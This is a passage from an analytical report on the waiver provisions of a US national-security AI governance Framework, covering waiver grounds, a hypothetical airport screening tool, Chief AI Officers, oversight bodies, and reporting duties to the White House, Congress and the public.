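6. The waiver runs from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026.

The fourth point is the legal basis. The officer could also try the first ground, arguing that the checks increase the risk to safety because a real threat might go unnoticed in the backlog. This argument might work even though the checks clear thousands of innocent people, since the clause did not require a net increase in risk. The third ground would be very hard to establish. A backlog is a serious problem, but the officer would have to find that checking flags would itself cause exceptionally grave damage to the country.

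An obvious alternative to the waiver is to set the tool to send only its 2,400 highest-scoring flags each week, all of which the existing analysts could check. The agency would miss some lower-scoring threats and might reasonably decide that this was too dangerous. The officer did not have to consider this option or explain why the agency had rejected it.

The other eleven practices would remain binding, and practice 1, which requires the agency to weigh benefits and risks, might still prevent it from using the tool. With 96% of flags wrong and no analyst to catch the errors, the agency would struggle to justify using it. The officer could try to waive practice 1 as well, but would need a separate finding that assessing the tool would impede operations. The volume of flags would not support that finding, because the agency has to assess the tool, not each passenger.

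Rules that cannot be waived would also continue to apply. A human official would still have to make any final decision to admit a passenger to the country or refuse entry, although that official might rely on a flag that nobody had checked.

If the agency extended the tool to land borders in January 2026, the officer would have to reassess the waiver. Otherwise it would lapse at the end of August 2026. But the rescission of 5 June 2026 would have removed the waived requirement before then, unless the department's own guidance still required practice 7.

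If the Framework had survived, the officer could probably have renewed the waiver easily. The agency would have had little reason to hire the 80 missing analysts while the tool ran unchecked, so the argument from volume would have been just as strong a year later. The Framework did not require a plan for returning to compliance, so a waiver meant for a temporary shortage could help make the shortage permanent.

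### The case for allowing waivers

The basic argument for waivers is that nobody can write twelve rules that suit every military and intelligence system, including systems that do not exist yet. In Just Security's collection, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that competitors such as China would not observe American limits. He wanted the categories of prohibited and high-impact uses kept under review so that they did not unduly restrict national security work. Pugh was writing about the categories, not waivers, but a waiver addresses the same concern for a single system without weakening the rule for everyone else.

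Waivers may also help cautious agencies adopt AI. CSIS observed that government staff often hold back because they fear breaking rules they do not know about, and that clear procedures for approving high-risk uses should ease that fear. An official with a written waiver knows the agency may proceed. Without one, the official must either abandon a useful tool or ignore a rule without leaving a record.

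American courts have long accepted the need for exceptions, and the classic discussion is in the D.C. Circuit's *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969). A Chicago station had to stop broadcasting at night so that it would not interfere with distant stations serving rural areas that had no local radio. It asked the commission for a waiver, proposing to limit the interference with a directional antenna. The commission refused with little explanation, and the court sent the case back for proper reasons. Judge Harold Leventhal reasoned that an agency's freedom to govern by general rules is closely tied to having a "safety valve" for special circumstances. He thought that a rule that ignores real hardship is more likely to be undermined, and that a limited exception lets the agency apply the rule more rigorously everywhere else.

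The D.C. Circuit also said that agencies must not let waivers strip a rule of its substance, and that they should grant waivers only under a relevant standard, preferably one written in advance. The Framework had a written standard, though its operations ground was loose. The greater difference is that the radio station had to persuade a regulator, while an agency under the Framework granted its own waivers.

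*In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of power to set aside rules made by Congress. "Little waiver" lets an agency deal with an exceptional case. "Big waiver" lets it set aside the central part of a regulatory scheme, as the Department of Education did with much of the No Child Left Behind Act. The Framework was presidential policy, not a statute, so the paper's constitutional arguments do not carry over, but the distinction is still useful. Barron and Rakoff also list the features of an imaginary "biggest waiver", which, as far as they know, Congress has never enacted. The table compares those features with the Framework's clause.

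| Feature of the broadest possible waiver | Did the Framework's clause have it? |
|---|---|
| The agency can act without an application | Yes |
| The agency "may" waive but does not have to | Yes |
| The agency need not establish any specified facts | No; the officer had to find one of three grounds |
| The agency can waive any part of the scheme | Partly; all twelve practices, but not the prohibitions or the inventory |
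| The agency can waive other laws too | No |
| The waiver concerns issues of large consequence | Yes |
| The waiver applies to many outside parties | Only indirectly; the agency received the waiver, but its tool could affect thousands of people |
| The agency can attach new conditions | Not stated |

The clause resembled little waiver in its procedure, since an officer had to waive practices for one application or component at a time. Its reach was closer to big waiver, because an officer could lift all twelve practices, the core of the Framework's protection, for a given system. The better description would have depended on how often officers used the power. Deacon's *Administrative Forbearance* argues similarly that the case for letting agencies switch off statutory requirements is incomplete without knowing how they use that power.

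Barron and Rakoff nevertheless favor big waiver. They argue that Congress can write detailed rules when it knows that an agency can lift the ones that fail, and that those rules then provide a baseline for judging whatever the agency does instead. Similarly, the Framework's drafters could require every covered agency to test realistically partly because they had provided for exceptions, and an officer who granted a waiver had to identify the practice being dropped. But Barron and Rakoff also see a danger that lawmakers will take credit for strict rules while expecting officials to set them aside. *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, a scholarly reply, calls their defense misguided.

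Their defense also assumes some check from outside the agency. In a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, Peter Shane stressed that agencies may well have to justify a big waiver in court, with reasons and a factual record. He cited the Real ID Act as an example of bad drafting because it let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive all other federal statutes to build a border fence. The Framework's waiver clause was far narrower. But the Framework's drafters also disclaimed any right enforceable in court, so an officer had much less reason to expect that a judge would ever read the determination.

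### What civil society groups asked for

In July 2024, before the White House issued the Framework, twelve organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked for "clear and narrow parameters" on waivers so that each one would be "strictly necessary and time limited". They made the request in a letter to Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, and Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. The Brennan Center signed and published the letter.

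In its *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance*, the Brennan Center urged OMB to tighten the standards for civilian waivers and to oversee their use. When OMB issued the final guidance in March 2024, the Brennan Center (2024) objected that agencies still had "expansive discretion" to opt out, with no external review.

The White House met the request for a time limit, at least formally. A waiver would expire within a year unless an officer renewed it. Unlimited renewals weakened the limit considerably, but an officer had to reconsider the waiver each time.

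The Framework did not meet the request for strict necessity. The grave-damage ground came close, but an officer could avoid it by using the operations ground, which did not require a search for alternatives. Tighter wording was available in a law that Barron and Rakoff quote, which governs the commercial businesses that the Pentagon runs as cover for intelligence work abroad. The Secretary of Defense may waive certain administrative laws for such a business if compliance would create an unacceptable risk of exposing an authorized intelligence activity, and then only "to the extent necessary to prevent such compromise". The Framework had no equivalent of that last phrase.

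Reactions to the finished policy were similarly divided. In Just Security's collection, Brianna Rosen concluded from the waiver provision that the executive branch was "not tying its hands". This did not surprise her, but she objected that intelligence agencies would oversee their own waivers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House science official, was more hopeful about the Framework as a whole. He thought it would take time to learn whether the policy's many exceptions were real edge cases or enormous holes.

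A necessity test would have changed the result in the airport example. The Chief AI Officer would have had to explain why the agency could not send fewer flags. If 20 analysts could check the most serious ones in time, the waiver should have failed.

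## The Chief AI Officer and the other accountable officials

Each agency's Chief AI Officer decided on waivers and was also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI. President Biden combined the two jobs deliberately. NSM-25 gave the officer "primary responsibility" for managing the agency's use of AI, promoting AI innovation and managing the risks, in coordination with other officials.

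### The officer's duties

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* listed 18 duties for the Chief AI Officer, some of which were about promoting AI. The officer had to identify uses of AI that would advance the agency's mission, remove barriers to responsible use, and advocate for its benefits within the agency and, as appropriate, to the public. The officer also had to recommend investments and advise on staffing and purchasing.

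The officer also had to oversee compliance with the risk rules, carry out risk assessments as necessary, and set up controls so that the agency used only AI that complied with the Framework. Another duty was to work with officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties and safety to help write further risk guidance. Most of the remaining duties involved coordination, such as supporting the agency's work in interagency groups and standards bodies.

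Separately, the officer chaired the agency's AI governance board or chose who did.

There is a decent argument for making one person responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks. A risk official with no say over budgets or plans may not hear about a tool until it is nearly finished, whereas an official who promotes AI sees projects early and can shape them. But the Framework did not rank the two duties, and they conflict when the officer receives a waiver request, because refusing it delays a tool the officer is supposed to promote.

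The same officer could also evaluate a tool, chair the board that received the evaluation, and waive a practice that the tool did not meet. The Framework suggested the Chief AI Officer as a possible independent evaluator under practice 3, and the agency had to make the evaluation available to the governance board.

### Where the office came from

The Framework's 18 duties supplemented those in a statute, three executive orders and M-24-10. The statute, section 6702 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023, required the head of each intelligence agency to choose a senior official to oversee and coordinate AI work, including the purchasing, technology, staffing and financial management needed to adopt AI.

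The Framework cited this clause as section 6702(b), which was out of date. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress had inserted a new subsection (b) in December 2023 and relettered the old one as (c). The new (b) covered AI policies that the Director of National Intelligence had to write, so the Framework, read literally, gave every Chief AI Officer a share in writing them. The drafters almost certainly meant the original clause, and the mistake did not affect waivers.

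The clause covered only intelligence agencies, did not use the title Chief AI Officer, and did not mention risk or waivers. Congress wanted the Director's policies to address ethics, and the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on FY23 Intelligence Authorization Act* accordingly described section 6702 as covering both "effective and ethical use". But the only tasks Congress spelled out for the designated official were about adopting AI.

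Congress later adopted the title in Section 6602 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. As amended, the U.S. Code requires each intelligence agency to have a Chief AI Officer with "lead responsibility" for overseeing and coordinating AI work, but it still gives the officer no power to waive anything. Intelligence agencies therefore had to keep their Chief AI Officers when Trump rescinded the Framework six months later, but the officers lost the waiver power it had given them.

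The position of Chief AI Officer for the whole intelligence community is less secure. The amended law does not expressly create it. The law assigns the officer some work on testing standards but lets the Director give that work to someone else. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee passed a bill that would expressly create the position. Under the bill, the officer would advise the Director and lead strategies for adopting AI, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

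The executive orders were a weaker foundation. Trump revoked Executive Order 14091, Biden's order on racial equity, on the same day he revoked Executive Order 14110. The other, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, was Trump's own order on trustworthy AI in government. The revocations did not eliminate the Chief AI Officer posts, because NSM-25 and the Framework required agencies to have them. But an officer whose authority was questioned in May 2025 would have had less to cite in support of it than six months earlier.

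### Who could stop a waiver

A waiver did not need the department head's approval, but the department head could probably stop one. In NSM-25, Biden left officials' existing authority in place and made agency heads responsible for monitoring and mitigating AI risks. A department head who opposed a waiver could order staff to stop using the tool, tell the Chief AI Officer to revoke the waiver, or replace the officer. The department head could also use this authority to press for a waiver. The ban on delegation kept the officer from handing waiver decisions to junior staff, but it did not protect the officer from that pressure.

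ICD 505 complicated this for intelligence agencies because it listed issuing waivers among the duties of agency heads, while the Framework reserved the decision for Chief AI Officers. The best way to reconcile them is to read ICD 505 as making the agency head responsible for having a waiver process, with the Chief AI Officer making each decision. ICD 505 was supposed to advance the Framework, and a directive from the Director of National Intelligence could not override policy ordered by the President. Still, an agency head who wanted to sign a waiver personally could find some support in ICD 505's wording.

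The **AI governance board** had no formal role in waivers. Any member could object to a waiver at a meeting, but the Framework did not require the board to discuss waivers or let it overrule one. The board had to meet as often as necessary to evaluate whether AI was performing as intended. Its members had to include senior officials responsible for information technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil liberties, acquisition, budget, law, and the agency's core mission. M-24-10 required the deputy secretary to chair the board at large civilian agencies, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, but the Framework did not require a chair that senior.

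Privacy and civil liberties officers had the strongest claim to be consulted before the Chief AI Officer granted a waiver. The Framework's consultation clause let the Chief AI Officer consult "other relevant agency officials" instead, but these officers also had a statutory right to be consulted. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000ee-1, agency heads must ensure that decision makers consult these officers and that the officers have access to the material and staff they need. The officers report directly to the agency head, so one whom the Chief AI Officer had bypassed could have complained to the head and cited the statute. But the statute gives them only an advisory role, with no power to veto a decision.

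The Framework also told each agency head to designate officials to oversee the agency's AI. At a minimum, these officials had to cover privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety, so some of them would have been the existing privacy officers. They reported to the agency head or the principal deputy, which put them outside the Chief AI Officer's control. The Framework said agencies "should" consider, but did not require, tasks such as reviewing reports of misuse, documenting incidents, and making sure that people could complain, anonymously if appropriate. Department heads did have to provide enough funding, training and information for the work.

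| Official or body | Before a waiver | After a waiver | Power to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department head | No required role | Received a report | None stated, but could order the agency to stop using the tool |
| AI governance board | No required role | No required role | None |
| Privacy and civil liberties officer | Gave advice, unless the Chief AI Officer consulted other officials instead | Included the waiver in annual reporting | None |
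| Other designated oversight officials | Could give advice if asked | Could review misuse and advise the agency head | None |
| National Security Advisor | No required role | Received a report | None stated |
| ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer, for intelligence agencies | No required role | Had access to the waiver | None |

The officials with the most reason to object could only try to persuade. Within the agency, only the person responsible for the mission that the waiver was supposed to help could overrule the Chief AI Officer.

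### Accountability for developers, operators and users

Pillar IV required agencies to update their policies as needed to ensure "adequate accountability" for the people who developed, deployed and used AI. The updated policies had to:

- identify who assesses the risks at each stage of an AI system's life
- establish ways to hold developers, operators, users and other relevant personnel accountable for their contributions to an AI system's decisions and their use of them
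- require appropriate documentation
- provide for reporting and investigating misuse, and for correcting it

Agencies also had to set standard training requirements, including risk training for officials who decided whether to deploy AI. They had to update whistleblower protections as appropriate, so that anyone using AI for military or intelligence purposes could report concerns about harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety.

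Agencies had to decide almost everything else. Pillar IV set no penalties and no deadline, and it left open whether an operator would be at fault for an honest mistake or only for carelessness. The Framework's list of accountable people did not mention the Chief AI Officer, although the term "relevant personnel" was broad enough to include one. It was also unclear how agencies should treat contractors' developers. An agency can discipline its own staff, but it usually needs suitable contract terms to hold a company to account.

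A waiver makes the gap larger. Suppose the invented airport tool falsely flags a passenger, no analyst checks the flag, and an officer questions the passenger for three hours because of it. The developers built what the agency ordered, the officer followed procedure, and the Chief AI Officer had lawfully waived the check. The head of the screening unit is still accountable for the tool in general, but has not broken a rule. Because the waiver removed the duty to check, the agency cannot hold anyone responsible for skipping the check, which would otherwise have been the most obvious failure.

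The agency could have filled this gap by making Chief AI Officers answerable for foreseeable harm from their waivers. The Framework permitted this but did not call for it. In intelligence agencies, ICD 505 made the Chief AI Officer responsible for setting up the process for identifying who was accountable for inaccurate or unexpected AI outputs. An officer who had waived a safeguard could therefore have designed the process used to decide who was accountable for the errors that followed.

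### Who held the post

Public records identify most of the main agencies' Chief AI Officers for part of the period, but they are patchy.

| Agency | Chief AI Officer | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Radha Plumb until January 2025; Douglas Matty until December 2025; Andrew Mapes, acting; Cameron Stanley by September 2026 | The post combined digital technology, data and AI |
| ODNI | John Beieler from April 2024; Allison Curran by late 2026 | Both led science and technology; Curran was also a deputy director |
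| CIA | Lakshmi Raman, during 2025 | Director of AI |
| NSA | Vinh Nguyen in September 2024; later left | None known |
| Homeland Security | Eric Hysen until January 2025; David Larrimore until April 2025 | Chief information officer (Hysen); chief technology officer (Larrimore) |
| FBI | Unclear | Unclear |

The Defense Department had the best-documented turnover. Matty left to work on the Golden Dome missile defense program, and his deputy, Mapes, took over temporarily. DefenseScoop (2025) described an "exodus of senior leaders" and technical staff from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) that year. Any waiver Matty granted in November 2025 would have passed to an acting successor within weeks. CDAO's *Leadership* page describes Stanley's job as accelerating the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. It does not mention compliance, though an official biography is not a full job description.

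Homeland Security lost two Chief AI Officers in four months. Nextgov (2025) reported that after Hysen left, Larrimore held the post while also serving as chief technology officer, and led about 150 employees and contractors. Larrimore left in April 2025, the month agencies had to start following the minimum practices.

Beieler became the intelligence community's first Chief AI Officer while also running science and technology at ODNI, MeriTalk (2024) reported. He also led a council of Chief AI Officers from all 18 intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network. It is unclear when he gave up the post, and in July 2026 Federal News Network could not establish whether anyone held it. ODNI's *Leadership*, a page that dates from after August 2026, lists Curran as Chief AI Officer, science director and deputy director for policy and capabilities.

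The CIA's AI leadership seems to have been more stable. Raman was running its Office of Artificial Intelligence in spring 2025, when she gave a speech covered by Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* calls her both AI Director and Chief AI Officer. It is unclear whether she still held those titles in June 2026.

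At the NSA, Vinh Nguyen held the role under the title Chief Responsible AI Officer. The National Cryptologic Foundation's short biography, *Vinh X. Nguyen*, describes him as accountable for speeding up AI adoption and for doing so legally, with privacy protection and appropriate transparency. He had moved to the Council on Foreign Relations by the time of Lawfare's author page, *Vinh Nguyen*.

The Chief AI Officer is hardest to identify at the FBI. The bureau's director, Kash Patel, wrote in May 2026 that AI was "central to everything we do", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). The job of its chief information officer, Karl Schumann, includes promoting responsible AI adoption, but that does not make him its Chief AI Officer. The bureau told MeriTalk that it does not comment on personnel matters. In NSM-25, Biden put the Justice Department's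 Chief AI Officer, not one from the FBI, on the group that coordinated national security AI.

Dual roles were common outside these six agencies too. The NGA, the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, gave the post to Mark Munsell, who already ran its data and digital innovation directorate. This helps in practice because someone who runs an agency's technology will understand the burden a safeguard imposes. But the person deciding on a waiver may also have built the tool, or may need it to succeed.

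The Framework made no provision for a vacancy in the Chief AI Officer post. Because the officer could not delegate waivers, an agency with nobody in the post, even temporarily, arguably could not grant new ones, which would have been the cautious result. But existing waivers would have stayed in effect with nobody clearly responsible for reassessing or revoking them.

### The objection that agencies would police themselves

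The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected as soon as the policy came out. "National security agencies must not be left to police themselves," Patrick Toomey said in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*. The ACLU thought the government had given the agencies too much discretion, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024). In Just Security's collection, Toomey argued at greater length that agencies had secretly expanded surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the new policy left out many of the lessons about transparency.

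Brianna Rosen made a similar complaint about waivers, saying that an intelligence community that ran its own waiver process would be "grading its own homework". She was responding to NSM-25 and described the Framework as still to come. The Framework partly met her concern by requiring written findings and reports, but it left the same officer to decide on waivers and review them each year.

The objection is a little too simple if it treats an agency as a single person. In a department the size of Defense, the Chief AI Officer might never have met the team that wanted a waiver, and could have had good reasons to refuse. An officer who also ran the agency's AI work was much closer to such teams. At the CIA, for example, Raman would have been making a decision about her own office if a tool from the Office of Artificial Intelligence had needed a waiver. There is no public evidence that she or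 anyone else granted such a waiver.

Whether internal checks could make up for this depends on the officials who run them. Faiza Patel argued in the same collection that Homeland Security's oversight offices had consistently failed to stop religious profiling, political surveillance and intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' weak powers and a lack of support from leadership. Patel works for an advocacy group, but her examples are specific. The Framework left both weaknesses largely in place, promising oversight officials resources but giving them no new power over waivers.

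Ashley Deeks was more open to internal checks. She thought the governance boards, or the coordination group of Chief AI Officers, might be enough to make officials justify their decisions to one another. But neither body was well suited to reviewing waivers. The Chief AI Officer controlled who chaired the board, and the coordination group consisted mainly of officials with the same two jobs and the same incentives. The group's task was to harmonize policies, and agencies did not have to submit their waivers to it.

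The best reply to Toomey and Rosen is that the ban on delegation made it clear who was responsible. When a committee approves a risky decision, each member can blame the others. Under the Framework, an inspector or a new department head who found a bad waiver would know whose decision it was. An outside board would not necessarily provide this advantage.

Knowing who granted a waiver is useful only if someone is willing to act on it. The Framework attached no consequence to a poorly justified waiver. The department head could discipline the officer, but might well have wanted the waiver. Turnover weakened accountability further, because it was hard to make an officer who had left for another job answer for a waiver still in force.

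The officer also had more incentive to grant waivers than to refuse them. Refusing one would have annoyed colleagues at once, because they would have had to delay a tool or hire more staff. Granting one would have caused the officer trouble only if the tool did harm, the harm came to light, and someone connected it to the missing safeguard. In secret work, that could take years or never happen. Having an identified decision-maker therefore does little to prevent a scandal and is most useful after one has happened.

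In NSPM-11, the White House instead made "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable and did not mention Chief AI Officers. The Framework could have answered much of the objection while keeping a single decision-maker, by barring officers from deciding on waivers for tools their own offices had built and requiring them to attach the privacy officer's written advice to each determination. Either change would have made it harder for officers to approve their own work unchallenged, while keeping the decision inside the agency and protecting its secrets.

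## How waivers were recorded and reported

Chief AI Officers had to send the National Security Advisor the details of each waiver within three days. Congress would normally learn of the waiver months later, in a yearly report, and the public might see only the number of waivers.

### The reporting duties

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* provided for seven records that could show a waiver.

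| Record | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central log | None stated | None; the Chief AI Officer kept it | Not specified | None required |
| First notice | Immediately after granting or revoking a waiver | Agency leadership | Scope, justification and supporting evidence | None required |
| Second notice | Within three days | Department head and National Security Advisor | Scope, justification and supporting evidence | None required |
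| Inventory of high-impact uses | Yearly | National Security Advisor | Each use's purpose, benefits, risks and risk management | None required |
| Section 803 report | At least yearly | Congress, the agency head and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Every waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence, with protection for sources and methods | As far as secrecy rules and other law allowed |
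| AI oversight report | At least yearly | Agency head, at a minimum | Oversight work, such as evaluations of risk management | As far as secrecy rules and other law allowed |
| Waiver count | Yearly | The public | Total waivers and number still active | Full |

Section 803 of a 2007 law, passed in response to the 9/11 Commission, already required privacy and civil liberties officers to report on their work. The Framework added waivers to the contents of this Section 803 report. Agencies could also include the AI oversight report in it.

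### Notices inside the executive branch

The Framework required Chief AI Officers to "centrally track" waivers but did not specify what the log had to contain, how long to keep it, or who could read it, so a log could have been just a list of file names. A more detailed log would have shown patterns that no single notice could, such as one office asking for a waiver of the same practice for every tool it bought.

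The two notices were more useful because they had to explain each waiver. But they did not have to include the privacy officer's advice, so the National Security Advisor could read a persuasive justification without learning that the officer had objected.

The Chief AI Officer had to send a notice only when "granting or revoking" a waiver. If a renewal did not count as a new grant, the National Security Advisor might have received one notice and then nothing while the waiver ran for years. The yearly inventory would have only partly filled this gap. It had to include uses operating under waivers, but the Framework did not require agencies to mark those uses or name the practice they had waived.

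A footnote let the Secretary of Defense combine reports from the department's components into a single report to the National Security Advisor. The Director of National Intelligence could do the same for the intelligence community. This would have meant fewer separate notices to the White House, but the three-day deadline made combining reports difficult. If the National Security Agency (NSA) granted a waiver on a Monday and the Defense Intelligence Agency granted one that Friday, no single report could have covered both on time.

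On a stricter reading, the footnote allowed a combined report only for waivers granted within the same few days. But it set no schedule, so a department could have read it as permission to report every few months. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so each of the two offices preparing a combined report could have assumed that the other would cover them.

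The inventory was useful mainly because it allowed a comparison between an agency's waivers and its total number of high-impact uses. Ten waivers among 12 high-impact uses would suggest that the agency routinely waived the safeguards, while ten among 500 would not. The National Security Advisor could make that comparison, but outsiders could not, because agencies did not have to publish the inventory.

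Congress had not required them to publish one either. As the ACLU and Brennan Center pointed out in *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024), the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence community from its duty to publish AI inventories. (Civilian agencies must report information about their waivers as well as an inventory, under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).)

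### Reports to Congress and the oversight board

The Section 803 report was the Framework's only route for getting the details of a waiver to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Privacy and civil liberties officers* requires these officers to report at least once a year to their agency head, to the "appropriate committees of Congress" and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews whether counterterrorism measures respect privacy and civil liberties.

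The statute names six committees: the Judiciary and Intelligence committees of both chambers, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's oversight committee. It does not name the Armed Services committees, which oversee the Pentagon. The list is not exhaustive, so the Defense Department could have sent its report to them as well. But it could also have reported a waiver for a military targeting tool only to the six named committees, none of which focuses mainly on weapons.

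The statute does not mention waivers, but it requires officers to report the type of advice they gave and the response to it, which could have revealed a disagreement over a waiver. If a privacy officer had advised against a waiver and the Chief AI Officer had granted it anyway, the Section 803 report was the only document in which the privacy officer would have been legally required to give some account of the advice.

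Some agencies may have had no Section 803 report to put their waivers in. The law applies to Justice, Defense, State, Treasury, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, and to any other agency the oversight board designates. Energy and Commerce are not on the list, although the Framework named both as responsible for carrying it out. Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Framework presumed some AI work on nuclear materials to be high-impact. If the board had not designated these two departments, their privacy officers could still have reported waivers in the separate AI oversight report, but the only required recipient of that report was the agency head.

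Officers also had to protect intelligence sources and methods when they reported waivers. Because the law allows a classified annex, the better reading is that officers could move sensitive details there but still had to mention every waiver in either the report or the annex. A cautious agency might have left a waiver out entirely.

Even a complete report could have come too late to matter. The CIA's report for 2025 is dated 8 April 2026. If the agency had granted a full-year waiver on 22 April 2025, the day the minimum practices fell due, Congress would have read about it two weeks before it expired. ODNI published its report for 2024 in November 2025. At that pace, its report for 2025 would have appeared in November 2026, about 19 months after a waiver granted in April 2025, when the Framework was no longer in force.

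The invented airport waiver shows how much the records could differ. The Chief AI Officer grants it on 1 September 2025, so the National Security Advisor must receive the details, including the trial results, by 4 September. The inventory describes the tool and how the agency manages its risks, but it might not mention that analysts have stopped checking flags. The waiver adds one to the public count. If the department reports as quickly as the CIA did, Congress learns of the waiver in April 2026. By then the tool would have produced about 360,000 wrong flags, if the error rate in the trial held.

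None of these records had to describe what happened after an officer granted a waiver, so a committee could have learned why an agency dropped a safeguard without learning whether anyone was harmed. Matthew Guariglia, speaking for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a broader complaint to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, the day before Trump rescinded the Framework. He argued that secrecy keeps lawmakers and the public from knowing when generative AI makes mistakes (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*).

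### The public count

The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads "as appropriate" had to publish an unclassified report each year giving the total number of waivers in their agencies and how many were active.

A count of waivers would have shown whether agencies used the power, and a sudden rise would have given journalists and members of Congress a reason to ask questions. But it would not have shown which practices an agency had waived, for which system, or why. An agency that issued ten waivers, each excusing a minor system from an independent evaluation, would look worse than one that issued a single waiver covering all twelve practices for a tool that labels people as terrorists.

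Agencies classified their own tools, so a low waiver count was not evidence of good compliance. An agency could have many waivers because it had classified its tools honestly and taken the paperwork seriously.

The Framework did not define "total", which made changes over time hard to interpret. If each renewal counted as a new waiver, an agency that granted ten waivers in its first year and renewed them all in its second would report 20 in total and ten active. An agency that let its first ten lapse and then granted ten for different tools would report the same numbers, even though it had returned ten systems to full compliance. If renewals did not count, the first agency would report ten in total and ten active, and a reader could see that no waiver had ended.

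Adding the agencies' figures together could also have overstated the total. An NSA waiver could appear in both the Defense Department's count and the intelligence community's, and the Framework had no rule against counting it twice.

The phrase "as appropriate" is most naturally read as excusing departments with no national security AI, but a Secretary of Homeland Security could have argued that it left the decision to the department. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence could not have made that argument.

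The Framework did not set a date for the first count. If the year ran from the Framework's issue, the count was due by 24 October 2025. If it ran from the start of the minimum practices, the count was due by 22 April 2026, weeks before the rescission, so an agency that was slightly late could have avoided ever publishing a count.

### What agencies published

A general web search for waivers in Section 803 reports found no count from any agency, nor did searches for the ODNI and NSA reports. Agencies may still have granted waivers. The Defense Department, Homeland Security or the Justice Department could have published figures that these searches missed, and any agency could have reported waivers only in classified form.

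The CIA's *803 Report* (2026) is the most informative document because it covers the first eight months in which agencies had to follow the minimum practices. The CIA's privacy office made AI governance a priority in 2025, advised on the agency's AI governance policy, and "consulted on efforts to align" with the Framework and with OMB's M-25-21. The report does not mention waivers and has no classified annex that might have contained them.

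This is good evidence that at least one intelligence agency was still working to apply the Framework after Trump took office. It is weaker evidence of compliance, since "efforts to align" could describe anything from early drafts to final adjustments. ODNI's handling of ICD 505, its directive on AI, also suggests that the intelligence community treated the policy as still in force. ODNI signed the directive three days before Biden left office. It later made technical amendments to reflect Trump's first executive orders, but did not withdraw the directive.

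There are several possible reasons why the CIA reported no waivers:

- It may not have granted any, either because it followed all twelve practices or because it had classified few of its tools as high-impact.
- It may have granted waivers and reported them in a separate classified document to protect sources and methods.
- Its Chief AI Officer may have consulted other officials about a waiver, as the Framework allowed, and never told the privacy office.
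- The privacy office may have known of a waiver and failed to report it.

The first explanation seems the most likely, because agencies had so much freedom in classifying their own tools. But the CIA's report leaves out other details too. The statute requires an office to report the number and types of reviews it carried out, and the CIA's report describes its reviews without counting them. It does count complaints, listing 14 from staff and three from the public.

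The Framework did not require privacy officers to state that there had been no waivers, so the CIA's silence is not in itself a breach. For the public count, however, an agency with no waivers still had to report a total of zero. If the Director of National Intelligence never published a count, the most charitable explanation is that the Director thought the first one was not yet due.

The ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2025) does not help much, because it covers 2024 and agencies did not have to follow the practices until April 2025. It does show that privacy officials had access to the people who would decide on waivers. In 2024 the office advised the newly formed council of the intelligence community's Chief AI Officers, using ethics documents that predated the Framework.

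Department heads also had to keep public, unclassified lists of any categories they had added to the Framework's prohibited and high-impact uses, though the lists could have classified annexes. The lists would have helped explain the waiver counts, since a department that added categories would have more systems that needed either the safeguards or a waiver. The intelligence community's AI page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, lists four documents, including the Framework and interim guidance on large general-purpose models, but none is a list of added categories or a waiver count. Department heads had to add categories only "as needed", however, so the intelligence community may have had no added categories to list.

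Some waivers may never appear in any report, because the duty to report them ended with the rest of the Framework when the White House issued NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. For example, an officer who granted a waiver in February 2026 should have notified the National Security Advisor within three days, but the Section 803 report for that year would not normally come out until 2027. The statute will still require that report, but the Framework will no longer require it to include waivers.

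### The oversight board and the civil liberties offices

By the time the CIA issued its report, the oversight board could not function as Congress had designed it. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* gives the board five seats and sets a quorum of three. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Trump pressed the board's three Democratic members to resign in 2025, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The board confirmed in its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it lacked a quorum in September 2025, and Williams was still the only member in April 2026.

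The removals led to a lawsuit. In a November commentary for the Brennan Center, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) urged the court to protect the board's independence and wrote that Trump had fired two members without cause.

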